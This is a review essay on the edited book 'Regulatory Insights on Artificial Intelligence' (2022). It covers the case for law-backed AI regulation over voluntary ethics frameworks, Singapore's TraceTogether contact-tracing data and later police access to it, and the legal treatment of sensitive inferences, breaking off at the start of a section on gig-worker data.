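# Regulatory Insights on Artificial Intelligence: Research for Policy (2022), edited by Mark Findlay, Jolyon Ford, Josephine Seah and Dilan Thampapillai

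## What the book is and why it argues for law over voluntary ethics codes

*Regulatory Insights on Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled *Research for Policy*, is a 304-page collection of essays about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence and the mass use of data. Mark Findlay, Jolyon Ford, Josephine Seah and Dilan Thampapillai edited it, and Edward Elgar published it in June 2022. Most of the authors are legal scholars in Singapore or Australia. They wrote while governments and technology companies kept issuing lists of ethical principles for AI that nobody had to follow. The editors argue that such principles need to be backed by law.

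Scholars of regulation use the word to mean any sustained attempt to steer what people or organisations do. This includes both statutes with penalties and self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own code of conduct. The book's argument depends on who can enforce the rules. *Law-based regulation* means rules that courts or public authorities can enforce. An *ethical AI framework* is a published set of principles, such as fairness or transparency, that organisations adopt voluntarily. A firm that ignores its own framework may lose some reputation but nothing else. Under *enforced self-regulation*, a hybrid, organisations write and run their own rules, but a public authority approves the rules and can punish breaches.

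### Who made it, and for whom

Much of the research comes from the Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG) at Singapore Management University (SMU). In June 2018, Singapore's National Research Foundation and its media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, granted SMU's law school $4.5 million to set up the centre (Centre for AI & Data Governance, 2020). Findlay, a deputy director from the beginning, became director on 1 April 2020, early in the pandemic. The centre began researching the surveillance technology that Singapore was using against the virus, which helps explain why two of the book's eleven main chapters deal with Covid-19.

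The Australian side of the collaboration dates back at least to a seminar that CAIDG held with the Australian National University (ANU) College of Law on 11 and 12 April 2019. Researchers shared working papers on the first day, and people from industry and government joined the discussion on the second. One topic was how to give words like "transparency", "trust" and "responsibility" a more specific meaning. Ford is a professor at ANU and Thampapillai is an associate professor at the University of New South Wales; neither was on CAIDG's staff. Of the fifteen contributors, seven appear on the centre's June 2020 staff list and six are current or former ANU scholars. The other two, Megan Richardson and Normann Witzleb, wrote their chapter with one of the ANU group.

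Singapore's AI policy relies on voluntary guidance, so the centre's funding raises the question of whether it influenced the book. At a CAIDG conference in December 2019, a senior official of Singapore's data protection commission gave a keynote partly about the Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. A policy manager from the Infocomm Media Development Authority discussed parts of the framework the next day. One of the centre's funders was therefore also involved in the kind of approach that the book's editors consider inadequate. The book's main thesis shows no sign that the funding influenced it.

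Findlay and Ford wrote the introduction and three "Editors' reflections" of three or four pages each, which open the book's three groups of chapters. Chapters 3 to 6 are about personal data: the sensitive conclusions that AI systems draw from ordinary-looking data, the data that platform workers generate, and the tracking of infections in Singapore. Chapters 8 to 11 are about what happens to established parts of the law, such as contract and mediation, when software does some of the work. Chapters 13 to 15 cover ethical AI frameworks, algorithms on social media, and international trade in data. Chapter 13 comes oddly late, since it is probably the best starting point for readers who want the general argument first.

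The SMU Centre for Digital Law also lists six of the chapters (1, 4, 5, 6, 11 and 15) as working papers in its publications list, *Our Research*. A working paper can differ from the published chapter, so it matters which of the two a claim comes from.

According to the publisher, the book is for scholars and teachers, practising lawyers, and policymakers in regulation and governance. "Research for policy" is both the book's subtitle and the title of its introduction. For *Researching AI and Data Governance*, Wong interviewed four CAIDG researchers in December 2020 and January 2021 and found that their rather different projects shared the aim of shaping the policy agenda in Singapore, the region and beyond. At the centre, research for policy meant starting from a live problem, comparing how several countries handled it, borrowing from disciplines outside law, and drawing out what a policymaker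 could do. One researcher gave the example of pandemic surveillance in Singapore and Malaysia, neighbours that chose quite different controls even though what happens in one affects the other. She thought nobody could properly analyse either country's choice without comparing it with the other's.

Wong also writes that the centre's comparative method recognises the "diminished regulatory relevance of law" in this field, partly because international companies challenge the idea of a national legal system. The publisher's description of the book, however, calls law-based regulation "vital". The two views are compatible if the book is an attempt to restore law's role, which is how Ford describes it. In an interview with his university, ANU College of Law's *Reclaiming a place for the law in the AI age*, he said the aim was to bring law back into debates about governance. He said those debates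 had drifted towards voluntary self-regulation with no necessary connection to public law (the rules that bind the state) or private law (contracts, liability and the like).

### The missing governance piece

In *Ethical AI frameworks*, chapter 13 of the book, Ford (2022) bases the general case on an Australian example. In November 2019, after a public consultation, the Australian government released eight voluntary principles for organisations that use AI. They cover accountability, contestability (people can challenge a decision), fairness, transparency and explainability, privacy and security, reliability and safety, human-centred values, and the wellbeing of people, society and the environment. Digital Watch's *Australia issues AI ethics principles* records that several large companies, including Microsoft, Telstra and two of the country's big banks, agreed to try them out.

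In the chapter's abstract, Ford criticises a passage in the government's summary of the consultation that gives law only a "supplementary" role in governing AI. Under that approach, new regulation should come only where the market has failed to give effect to the principles and has left "clear gaps". Ford grants that this was not the government's formal position, but he thinks its strategy in effect rested on it.

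Ford had set out the reasoning at more length, and with less restraint, two and a half years before the book appeared. *Responsible AI* (2019), a post on his own blog, already uses the phrase "the missing governance piece". Lists of AI principles were common by then. Ford counted eight principles in Australia's, seven in Google's, five in the OECD's and 23 in the Future of Life Institute's. He thought the principles unobjectionable but inherently ambiguous, and he saw little point in arguing over whether eight was the right number. The lists didn't explain how the principles would take effect. His point was more or less that "comply" is an odd verb to use with an ethical principle, so he hesitated even to ask about compliance.

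Suppose a bank adopts the fairness principle, and its lending software then turns down one group of applicants more often than it should. Somebody has to notice, the applicants need somewhere to complain, whoever hears the complaint needs the power to see how the software works, and the bank needs a reason to fix it. The principle alone provides none of this. CAIDG's researchers ran into a small version of the problem when they held voluntary discussions with AI developers about ethics. Seah told Wong that when one company was asked whether it documented its systems and who could see the documents, it stopped talking and cited its non-disclosure agreements. Unlike a researcher, a regulator with the legal power to demand documents may not have to accept that answer.

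Ford's own proposal is less definite than his criticism. In *Responsible AI* he calls ethics-based approaches useful and complementary to law, and he asks governments to first settle whether AI is best approached through ethics or through law and regulation. He told ANU that the research interest behind the book was finding out how existing legal principles apply to new technology "and why they wouldn't". This suggests relying on existing courts, regulators and doctrines, adapted where necessary, at least as much as on a new AI statute. InnovationAus' *Govt AI ethics ignore our laws* quotes another critic, Dr Mann, who made much the same point when the principles came out, warning of "ethics-washing", in which a business displays its principles and bypasses laws that already bind it.

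Ford explained most clearly what he expects law to contribute when he wrote about banks in February 2019, just after a Royal Commission had reported on misconduct in Australian finance. He discussed responsive regulation, a theory associated with his ANU colleague John Braithwaite. In this theory, a regulator starts with persuasion and advice, then moves up to penalties if the firm does not change. Persuasion works because the firm knows that penalties are available, so the dialogue takes place "in the shadow of the axe", as Braithwaite puts it. Ford thought the scandal showed that Australian regulators had the power to penalise firms but were reluctant to use it. An ethical AI framework is weaker still, because it gives nobody that power.

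Ford also did not think that passing a statute was enough. Australia's Modern Slavery Act makes larger firms report each year on the risk of forced labour in their supply chains. He had studied how firms were preparing for it, and he warned that a duty to report did not guarantee lasting change inside a company or a measurable drop in slavery. Company officers told him and his co-authors that the Act was a "conversation starter". His argument is therefore for rules with credible consequences, which some laws lack.

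### The case for waiting

There are serious reasons to legislate slowly. A bad statute is hard to repeal. Statutes also take years to pass while AI products change in months, a mismatch that scholars call the pacing problem. The Australian Academy of Science says existing regulatory frameworks cannot keep pace with innovation, and asks for rules flexible enough not to burden research disproportionately. A law that describes today's systems in detail may miss next year's while still imposing paperwork on everyone it covers. Large firms can handle that paperwork more easily than small ones.

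Copying somebody else's law has its own danger. Nydia Remolina, one of the book's contributors, told Wong that international recommendations on financial regulation tend to be designed for the sophisticated banks of rich countries. Emerging economies that adopt them can end up solving problems they do not have, and may reduce lending as a result. AI rules copied from elsewhere could easily have similar effects.

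A voluntary framework, by contrast, is easy to revise. Singapore is the best example. It published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, revised it a year later, and added guidance on generative AI in 2024 and on AI agents in January 2026. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) calls the country's arrangements an "evolving governance framework", and the dates support that description. Few parliaments could have passed four statutes on the subject in seven years. Firms that try out a voluntary code also learn which parts work, and officials can use those lessons if they legislate later.

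Finally, the gap in existing law may be smaller than advocates of new law suppose. *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's advisory body on economic policy, proposes that officials first establish whether a use of AI raises the risk of serious harm compared with what would happen without it. They should then work out who can influence that risk and whether existing rules already deal with it, or could if extended or better enforced. They should write a new rule only if existing ones fall short, and should first try a technology-neutral rule, meaning one that applies whatever tool caused the harm.

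Ford told ANU that it is "too easy, self-serving and short-sighted" to say that regulation might stifle innovation, or that technology moves too fast for law to have a role. His better argument, in *Responsible AI*, is that by the time anyone can show that the market has failed to produce responsible AI, it will be rather late for legislators to start drafting. By then the technology is part of how banks, employers and agencies work. On this view, the government's test of "clear gaps" guarantees a late response.

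Waiting to legislate is also a choice that has effects. *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, a critique of Singapore's position in Issues in Science and Technology, treats soft regulation as a strategic decision to let market actors build most of the infrastructure. Whoever builds it gains power over data and accountability, and that power is already in place when a later law is written.

Ford seems right that a government should not wait for proof of market failure, but his timing argument does not show that a government acting early would write good rules. The pacing problem is a real objection to any statute that regulates a particular technology in detail. It has much less force against broad legal duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, which have outlasted many technologies. Ford and the Productivity Commission are closer on this point than they first appear, since both begin with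 existing law. They differ from the Australian framework of 2019, which put the market first.

Broad duties also have critics. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues argue that general legal principles are not enough, because AI systems are opaque, act with some autonomy and can spread risk through a whole economy. They want technology-specific rules that are flexible enough to adapt. Chesterman (2023), a law professor in Singapore, usefully separates the questions of why, when and how to regulate. Ford is strongest on why and reasonably strong on when, but he leaves much of the how open.

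### The position in 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards enforceable rules. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). Ford found such enforcement powers missing from the ethical frameworks. But the Act also gives the sceptics evidence that law can arrive late. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

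Australia came close to following in 2024, when its government consulted on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The Human Technology Institute's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) responded to that proposal. The National AI Plan of December 2025 did not adopt the guardrails and relied mainly on existing law. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Regulating AI*, written while ministers were still considering what to do, notes that the country had no AI-specific legislation.

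Ford would presumably count that as a partial win at best. Existing law now has the leading role it lacked in the 2019 framework, but it constrains companies only if regulators can enforce it. The Productivity Commission says that regulators will need more resources and skills where the solution is better enforcement. Singapore, by contrast, has kept to voluntary guidance for AI in general. Its record so far is better evidence that such guidance can keep up with the technology than that companies follow it.

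### Reception

The publisher's page for the book prints three pieces of praise under one heading, but only one comes from a review. The other two are endorsements from Woodrow Barfield, a visiting professor at the University of Turin, and Christoph Lütge of the Technical University of Munich. Lütge's endorsement is not fully independent, since CAIDG had named his university's Institute for Ethics in AI as a collaborator in 2020. ANU's research portal shows only four Scopus citations for chapter 13, the book's central chapter.

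Rob Clark reviewed the book in *Intellectual Property Forum*, the journal of the Intellectual Property Society of Australia and New Zealand. He found it "bursting with ideas" and wrote that it raises many more questions than it answers, which he considered a strength because the questions make a reader think hard about AI. Ford himself called the collection "rather eclectic". A regulator looking for a draft statute might find it less useful. Clark's point about unanswered questions also fits Ford's 2019 argument, in which Ford identifies what the ethical frameworks lack but leaves open which court, regulator or statute should supply it.

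## Trust and personal data in the Covid-19 pandemic

On 20 March 2020 Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a Covid-19 phone app. It was an early example of *contact tracing technology*, meaning apps or devices that record who was near whom so that health officials can find people exposed to an infection. Downloading it was voluntary, and officials said they would use the data only to reach people who might have caught the virus. No dedicated law required them to keep to this, so TraceTogether is a good test of the book's case for enforceable rules. Chapter 5 is about how residents felt about giving the government such data, and chapter 6 proposes institutions to control its use.

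### How TraceTogether worked

Nearby phones running the app exchanged Bluetooth signals, which the system could use to estimate how close two people had been and for how long. Each phone kept its own log for 25 days. If the owner tested positive, the log went to a government server, and contact tracers used it to work out whom to call. A separate system, SafeEntry, recorded visits to shops, offices and other premises through a QR code linked to the visitor's national identity number. Some other countries chose a decentralised design for contact tracing, in which the phones do the matching and the government holds no central list of contacts.

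The scheme soon stopped being entirely voluntary. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* that the government launched a wearable token in June 2020 for people without smartphones. In late December it began requiring people to check in with TraceTogether at restaurants, workplaces, schools, places of worship and shopping malls. Adoption rose from about 20% in May 2020 to more than 70% by December, according to Huang, Guo and colleagues (2022) in *Determinants of the acceptance and adoption of a digital contact tracing tool*.

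The slow start puzzled observers, because Singaporeans have a reputation for trusting their government. Sim and Lim (2020), in *Coronavirus*, a newspaper report from that May, quoted a 25-year-old student who, despite official assurances, had not downloaded the app for fear that it would reveal places visited. In the same month the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, published a survey on pandemic surveillance. Tan (2020), in *Less than half of residents agreeable to phone tracking to fight virus*, reported that 49% of residents would accept the tracking of their phone data without their consent, while 58% would accept security cameras to monitor people's movements. The phone question described a harsher measure than TraceTogether, which still asked for consent at that point. Even so, the gap between the two figures suggests that people were judging each technology separately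 rather than relying only on their general trust in the government.

### What residents thought before the pandemic

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the SMU legal scholars Ong and Loo asked Singapore residents how concerned they were about the government and businesses collecting certain categories of personal data. The abstract of their chapter, *Gauging the acceptance of contact tracing technology* (2022), reports that respondents worried less about the government than about businesses for most kinds of data, but still had a "moderately high" level of concern about the government.

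People were more concerned about the government if they had higher incomes, had more education, or felt more exposed to AI in their own lives. These associations held for the three kinds of data that Ong and Loo considered relevant to contact tracing: health history, location, and information about friends on social networks. The survey is probably the one in Ong and Loo's (2021) dataset, *Singapore residents attitudes to organisations' use of AI and data mining practices*, which is dated 2019 in its title. The National Research Foundation, which also helped to fund CAIDG, paid for that survey.

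The findings partly explain the puzzle. "Singaporeans trust the government" can mean that they trust it more than they trust companies, and someone can do so without wanting either to have a record of their movements. The early date is an advantage because neither fear of the virus nor publicity about the app could have influenced the answers.

The survey's early date also limits what it can show about TraceTogether. People who object to the government collecting their location in a normal year may agree to it in an epidemic, when the data could protect their parents. The survey's categories also do not quite match the data TraceTogether collected. The app logged proximity to other devices, including those of strangers on a bus, rather than a location history or a list of online friends. Stated concern is only a rough guide to behaviour, and because the abstract gives no percentages, "moderately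 high" does not establish that most residents would have refused the app. Ong and Loo's conclusion that such concerns matter for the success of government data projects is plausible for voluntary projects but weaker for compulsory ones.

### Why, when, where and what to regulate

Chapter 6, *Regulating personal data usage in COVID-19 control conditions* (Findlay and Remolina, 2022), considers what a government could do about people's fears. Findlay and Remolina (2020) first made the argument in a CAIDG working paper of the same title, about two months after TraceTogether's launch. The chapter's abstract has the same four questions and much the same three-part proposal as the working paper, which gives the reasoning behind them.

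The chapter argues that pandemic technologies need regulation because they produce and share personal data, which nobody should do without responsible governance. The authors accept that the virus threatened lives, so they think a regulator has to weigh privacy against individual and collective safety.

The working paper recommends putting protections in place as the technology rolls out, rather than waiting until the emergency has passed to restore normal protections. Nobody can say in advance when the emergency will end, and the decision to declare it over may be more political and economic than medical. Ford uses similar reasoning to argue against waiting to regulate AI.

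As for *where*, regulation should follow the data wherever someone produces, stores, accesses or uses it. Findlay and Remolina warn that the people best able to assert privacy rights tend to be those who already have private space. Migrant workers confined to hostels, prisoners and care home residents have less private space and are less able to assert those rights, but regulators should not overlook them for that reason.

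*What* refers to the choice of regulatory tool, from direct command to light-touch compliance. The choice depends on urgency, how far people cooperate, and competing demands for the same data. The authors also ask *who*, and as a rule of thumb they give the first duty to prevent a technology's misuse to whoever promotes and runs it.

### Surveillance that outlives the crisis

The main concern in the working paper is that officials will keep data after a lockdown ends and find new uses for it. For example, a government could use identity numbers to link the seemingly harmless records from entry QR codes to people's travel history, religion or financial standing, and then use the same entry system to keep certain people out. Removing names from the data only partly protects people. The paper cites a 2013 study in which two randomly chosen points of time and place were enough to single out half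 of the people in a dataset.

Findlay and Remolina want legislators to attach sunset clauses to emergency powers, so that the powers lapse on a set date unless parliament renews them. Scotland's coronavirus statute was to expire after six months, with at most two extensions of six months each. They concede that renewal can become a formality. The 2003 review of Britain's 2001 anti-terrorism law, which allowed the indefinite detention of foreign suspects, involved little scrutiny. They therefore also want expiry triggers built into the technology, which would make deletion "a mechanical consequence" of the crisis ending.

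### The three bodies

The proposal combines a regulator, a set of operating units and support for outside groups.

The regulator would be a COVID Personal Data Commissioner, an independent agency created by statute. It would license technologies and databases, set expiry requirements, hear complaints, and rule on applications to access data. The published abstract describes "an independent agency" that researches data problems in the move out of the crisis, but does not mention licensing. According to the working paper, a new agency is preferable because many existing data protection authorities lack the necessary reach. Some cannot examine what the public sector does with data, a serious gap when the government runs the app.

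Each technology would have an enforced self-regulation unit under the commissioner. The unit would write its own compliance guidelines in consultation with the commissioner, run the system responsibly and eventually dismantle it. The commissioner would enforce this arrangement through its power over licences.

The third part, Civil Society Empowerment Initiatives, would give lasting support to the volunteer and community groups that formed during the pandemic. Findlay and Remolina present these groups partly as a way to compensate if strict data protection hampers disease control. They also expect civil society to monitor the technologies and check that people understand the risks.

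Suppose a nurse and a student sit near each other on a bus, and their phones log the contact. Under the working paper's scheme, the agency promoting the app would already have applied for a licence. The commissioner grants the licence on conditions that specify what the data is for, where the agency may store it, when it expires, and what the agency must tell the public in plain language. Community groups test whether people have understood.

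The nurse then tests positive and the log goes to the server. The operating unit has to check that the match is accurate, because a false one could put the student in quarantine needlessly. If that happens, the student can complain to the commissioner. If another ministry asks for the record, the commissioner decides whether it may have it. The unit erases the record on its expiry date. Anyone who wants to keep it longer must justify doing so in an open review in which the student can take part. Once the epidemic is over, the unit shuts down the server and the commissioner can verify the shutdown.

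The commissioner's reporting arrangement looks like a weak point in the design. The commissioner would report to a board that includes public and private "data-harvesters and users" alongside civil society and other regulators, so the organisations that need licences would help to oversee the body that grants them.

### Cost and state power

Findlay and Remolina expect readers to object that the scheme is expensive and complicated. They reply that the commissioner could sit inside an existing data protection authority and share its staff and systems, and that the statute would be simple because the commissioner's duties are so narrow. This answers the objection about cost, but it is hard to reconcile with their reason for wanting a new agency. A commissioner housed in an authority that cannot investigate the government would need wider powers than the authority itself, and a law granting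 them might not be as "uncontentious" as they expect.

They also anticipated the complaint that the plan relies too heavily on the state. They answered that the operating units and civil society groups mostly regulate themselves, and that most problems would be solved at that level without the commissioner. That works reasonably well for a company's app, but with Singapore's TraceTogether, the self-regulating unit would itself have been part of the government. They more or less concede this elsewhere in the working paper, where they write that neither self-regulation nor community activism can adequately control state surveillance and that this task needs a powerful independent agency. For TraceTogether, then, the plan's safeguards depend almost entirely on the commissioner.

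The authors offer two incentives for holders of such useful data to give it up, which are the public's trust during the next pandemic and an international reputation for good practice. Both incentives are real, but the benefits come slowly, and a police force with an unsolved murder has a more immediate reason to want the data.

### Police access and the end of the system

In January 2021 a minister told Singapore's Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. Their authority came from the ordinary law of criminal procedure, which lets investigators demand evidence and which the earlier assurances had not changed. Kang and colleagues note that some members of the public were disappointed and said they would use TraceTogether less.

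The government responded with legislation, which Parliament passed in February 2021, restricting police use of contact tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Check-ins ended in most places in April 2022. In February 2023 the government closed TraceTogether and SafeEntry and announced that it had deleted the identifiable data, except for data connected with one murder case.

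This is strong evidence for the book's general thesis, because a statute overrode an official assurance and another statute was needed to restore part of it. Findlay and Remolina had warned of something similar in 2020, when they wrote about data being used for purposes beyond the virus. Their scheme would have helped only if Parliament had drafted it carefully, since a licence condition limiting data to contact tracing would not normally override a police power in an Act. The law creating the commissioner would have had to require investigators to apply to the commissioner too, or bar them from having the data at all.

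Their fear that surveillance would outlast the crisis proved less accurate. The government dismantled the system within a year of ending most check-ins, without a special commissioner. The damage came early, from a second use of the data that had been legal from the start, and no expiry date would have prevented it.

### What users did afterwards

If trust drives people to use such systems, they should have used them less after the disclosure. Huang and colleagues can partly test this with their survey of 3,943 patients and visitors at a large public hospital between July 2020 and February 2021, which sampled different people in each period.

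| Period | What was happening | Willing to use TraceTogether | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2020 | Token distribution | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| November to December 2020 | Approach of mandatory check-ins | 83.3% | 63.9% |
| January to February 2021 | News of police access | 86.3% | 85.1% |

Both figures kept rising, but they are weak evidence that people did not mind TraceTogether. By early 2021 it was hard to enter a shopping mall without it, and interviewers asked the questions face to face in a public hospital, which may have affected the answers. About half of the respondents had reservations about the type of data it collected, even though more than 80% thought it useful and necessary. A one-point rise in the study's score for data concerns was associated with 32% lower odds of being willing to use TraceTogether in the first period and 47% lower odds in the last, but the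 margins of error overlap, so the apparent strengthening may be due to chance. The link between concern and actual use did not strengthen in the same way, which is consistent with people using TraceTogether because they had to.

The study also complicates Ong and Loo's finding that education goes with greater concern. In the first period, when use was still largely voluntary, people with a tertiary education were more likely than others to be using TraceTogether. If they were also more concerned, quite a few people must have worried about the system and used it anyway. *Nationwide Adoption of a Digital Contact Tracing App* (2022) is closer to Ong and Loo's results on exposure to AI. In that study, privacy concerns contributed to negative attitudes to contact tracing through political distrust, and the effect was stronger among people who knew more about technology.

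Kang and colleagues surveyed 674 TraceTogether users twice, early in the programme and again after its full introduction. Those who trusted the government more at the start later saw more benefit in the system and had fewer privacy concerns. In 12 follow-up interviews, surveillance was the most common worry. Fears that the government would use the data for other purposes were most closely tied to whether people thought it was open about its actions. The survey probably understates distrust because it leaves out people who refused to use the system. But it suggests that Findlay and Remolina were right to strongly emphasise telling people what happens to their data.

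### Could outside groups do the monitoring?

Researchers at the SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance (CAIDG) placed even more weight on public involvement as the pandemic went on. In a paper included in *COVID-19 Responses* (2021), a compendium of the centre's pandemic research, Alicia Wee and Findlay argue that distrust makes surveillance technology less useful and less accurate. To remedy this, they propose involving citizens at every stage, from design to decommissioning.

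That depends on access to information. According to the 2020 working paper, civil society can monitor effectively only if it gets current details of how the technology operates. *Closed by Default* (Teo, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it would get them in Singapore. Between February and May 2022, Teo interviewed 21 activists, academics and journalists who work with data about the country. They described government data as closed unless officials chose to release it. They said requests for more data were often ignored or refused without explanation, and one academic said that nearly everyone eventually learns not to ask. Published data could also be hard to use, because crime statistics were lumped together and documents were in formats that software cannot easily read.

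Teo is active in the same circles, seven of the 28 people approached declined, and the interviews were about public data in general. The interviews are still the best available evidence on the people Findlay and Remolina would rely on. The working paper calls the health ministry's daily infection reports "exemplary". Both accounts can be true, because a government may publish a lot about an epidemic but very little about how it handles data.

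Activists built the Migrant Death Map without official help. It collates 455 recorded deaths of migrant workers between 2000 and 2022. But deaths leave traces outside government files, in news reports and among friends and relatives. Outside groups have no such traces to check when a contact record is deleted from a government server, so they could confirm the deletion only if a regulator had the power to inspect the server and the duty to publish its findings.

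## Inferred data and platform workers' data

Deleting a contact record does not delete what its holder has already inferred from it. Most data protection rules deal with the collection, storage and sharing of information. Chapters 3 and 4 examine the value and harm that arise later, when an organisation processes the information for another purpose. Chapter 3, *Artificial intelligence and sensitive inferences* by Clifford, Richardson and Witzleb (2022), covers AI inferences, and chapter 4 covers people who get their work through apps, such as drivers and couriers.

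### Why some data counts as sensitive

*Sensitive data* means categories of personal data, such as health or religion, that many laws protect more strictly than other data. The idea goes back to European privacy laws of the 1970s. *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a law firm's think tank, links it to the use of records of religion or politics by governments in twentieth-century Europe to find people to persecute. According to Quinn and Malgieri's *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2022), lawmakers now protect these categories because they think processing them endangers people more than processing other data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore prohibits such processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

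Legislatures disagree about which personal data to list as sensitive. The GDPR includes trade union membership but not bank details. China's list includes financial accounts, location tracking and all data about children under 14. Australia's includes criminal records, which the EU covers in a separate rule, while Singapore's data protection statute has no list. Countries also differ on whether to protect inferences drawn from data. Egypt's law protects sensitive data but not inferences about it, according to *Smart inference-driven risks* (2025). The chapter explains why some categories get extra protection and why they vary, according to its abstract, posted by CUHK Law (Witzleb's faculty in Hong Kong).

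### From a shopping basket to a diagnosis

A *sensitive inference* is a conclusion about a sensitive matter that a system draws from ordinary-looking data. Suppose a supermarket chain has a loyalty card and also runs pharmacies, so it knows that some cardholders have diabetes. It trains a model on those customers' grocery receipts, and the model finds combinations of purchases that are more common among them, perhaps sugar-free drinks, glucose tablets and a certain foot cream. Each item alone is only weak evidence of diabetes. The chain then runs the model on 100,000 cardholders who have never told it anything about their health.

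Suppose 5,000 of them have diabetes, and the model flags 80% of those and 5% of everyone else. It will flag 4,000 people correctly and 4,750 wrongly. If the chain sells the list to an insurer, it discloses the illness of the people flagged correctly, and those flagged wrongly may pay more because of an illness they do not have. People in both groups are unlikely to find out that this has happened.

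One inference can also lead to another. *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), notes that a name may suggest someone's religion or birthplace, which may in turn suggest their race. Systems can also make inferences that nobody intended. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy*, point to evidence that systems built to predict what users will do end up representing their political opinions, because people's beliefs shape their behaviour online. A company could therefore rely on sensitive information without explicitly recording it in any database.

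### Where the law could draw the line

In their abstracts, Clifford and his co-authors present this as a problem for policymakers and do not name a preferred solution. One possibility is to treat ordinary data as sensitive whenever it can reveal something sensitive. The EU's Court of Justice took roughly that view in August 2022, two months after the book came out.

Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The declarations did not mention sexual orientation, but a reader could deduce it from the partner's name. The GDPR left some doubt about whether that was enough, because it restricts data "revealing" religion or political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might imply a closer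 link. The judges rejected the distinction and held that data that can indirectly disclose someone's orientation belongs in the protected category, because otherwise the stricter rules would lose much of their effect.

That deduction was easy and usually correct, unlike a score calculated from groceries. Later judgments went further. In July 2023, in a case about Meta, the court said the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is true. In October 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even without a prescription and even though the customer might be buying for somebody else. Glucose tablets in a supermarket basket are fairly similar. But the reasoning has no obvious limit, and a shop that had to treat every receipt as a medical record would probably ask all its customers for blanket consent, which would not protect them.

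Australia is considering a later threshold. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026), a consultation paper on a draft bill released that August, gives the example of a business that records an order for a halal meal. The order is not sensitive merely because the business could deduce the customer's religion from it. If the business later deduces the religion to advertise a religious festival, it "collects" sensitive information when it first records, uses or discloses the conclusion, and generally needs consent. If it took the orders for that purpose, they are sensitive from the start.

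Under this rule the supermarket could keep its receipts but would normally need consent before compiling its diabetes list. That seems more workable than the EU position. The rule is weakest for the kind of system Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe, in which nobody records a conclusion and a regulator would have to show that the company was using ordinary data "as" sensitive data. The draft also extends the traditional list of sensitive data to include tracking data that locates a person to within 500 metres over time. Such data can reveal a health condition, for example when someone's phone is at a dialysis clinic three times a week.

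In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) propose regulating the quality of inferences. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people's rights to see, correct or delete them are much weaker in practice. For high-risk inferences, an organisation would have to explain in advance why the source data is an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences. The supermarket would have to defend a list on which more than half the names are wrong, though selling a more accurate list to an insurer might still be unacceptable.

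Solove (2023), in *Data Is What Data Does*, goes furthest, arguing that privacy law should focus on use, harm and risk instead of the nature of the data. This handles the receipts well, but it requires assessing harm case by case, whereas a small business could at least use the old lists to see which records needed care.

### Can AI infer everything from everything?

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, think people greatly overestimate AI when they claim it can infer anything about a person from any data. Much of the case for abandoning data categories depends on this claim. They use "privacy nihilism" to mean giving up on the categories because one believes the claim.

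Their main objection is that developers often make an inference look possible by measuring a convenient substitute for what they claim to measure. They call this "conceptual overfitting", meaning forcing a complex idea to fit data that represents it badly or has little to do with it. For example, software that scores job applicants' "employability" from video interviews might be trained on recruiters' ratings. It could predict those ratings well while measuring only what recruiters like on camera. They contrast such cases with AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures, which drew on a century of knowledge about proteins.

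The objection is strong against scores for employability, trustworthiness or emotion. It is weaker for diabetes, which doctors can define and test for, so a developer can at least check the predictions. Bad inferences still do harm when people act on them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI undermines any law that relies only on data categories. They favour contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by its type, sender, recipient and purpose. On that view, the pharmacy may know about a customer's diabetes but the insurer may not, regardless of which receipts it was inferred from.

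### The EU's rules in late 2026

An early draft of the European Commission's plan to simplify the GDPR would have overturned the 2022 ruling by limiting the stricter protection largely to data that directly reveals something sensitive. The Commission dropped the change in November 2025, to the relief of the chair of the EU's data protection board, as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

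The proposal does contain an exception for AI. Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes to European digital regulation* (2026) describes it as permission, with safeguards, for "residual" processing of sensitive data when developing and operating AI, meaning data that stays in a training set although the developer tried to keep it out. The EU's data protection authorities gave the AI provisions qualified support and asked for more safeguards. In October 2026 the member states agreed their position for negotiations with the European Parliament. They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The court's broad reading stands until those negotiations produce a law.

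### The data that gig workers produce

*Secondary data* is data that a service produces as a by-product and somebody then reuses or sells. A courier's app may log location, speed, waiting times, refused jobs and customer ratings. The platform needs some of this data to assign the next delivery. It can also sell the records through data brokers, or use them to predict traffic or an individual's behaviour.

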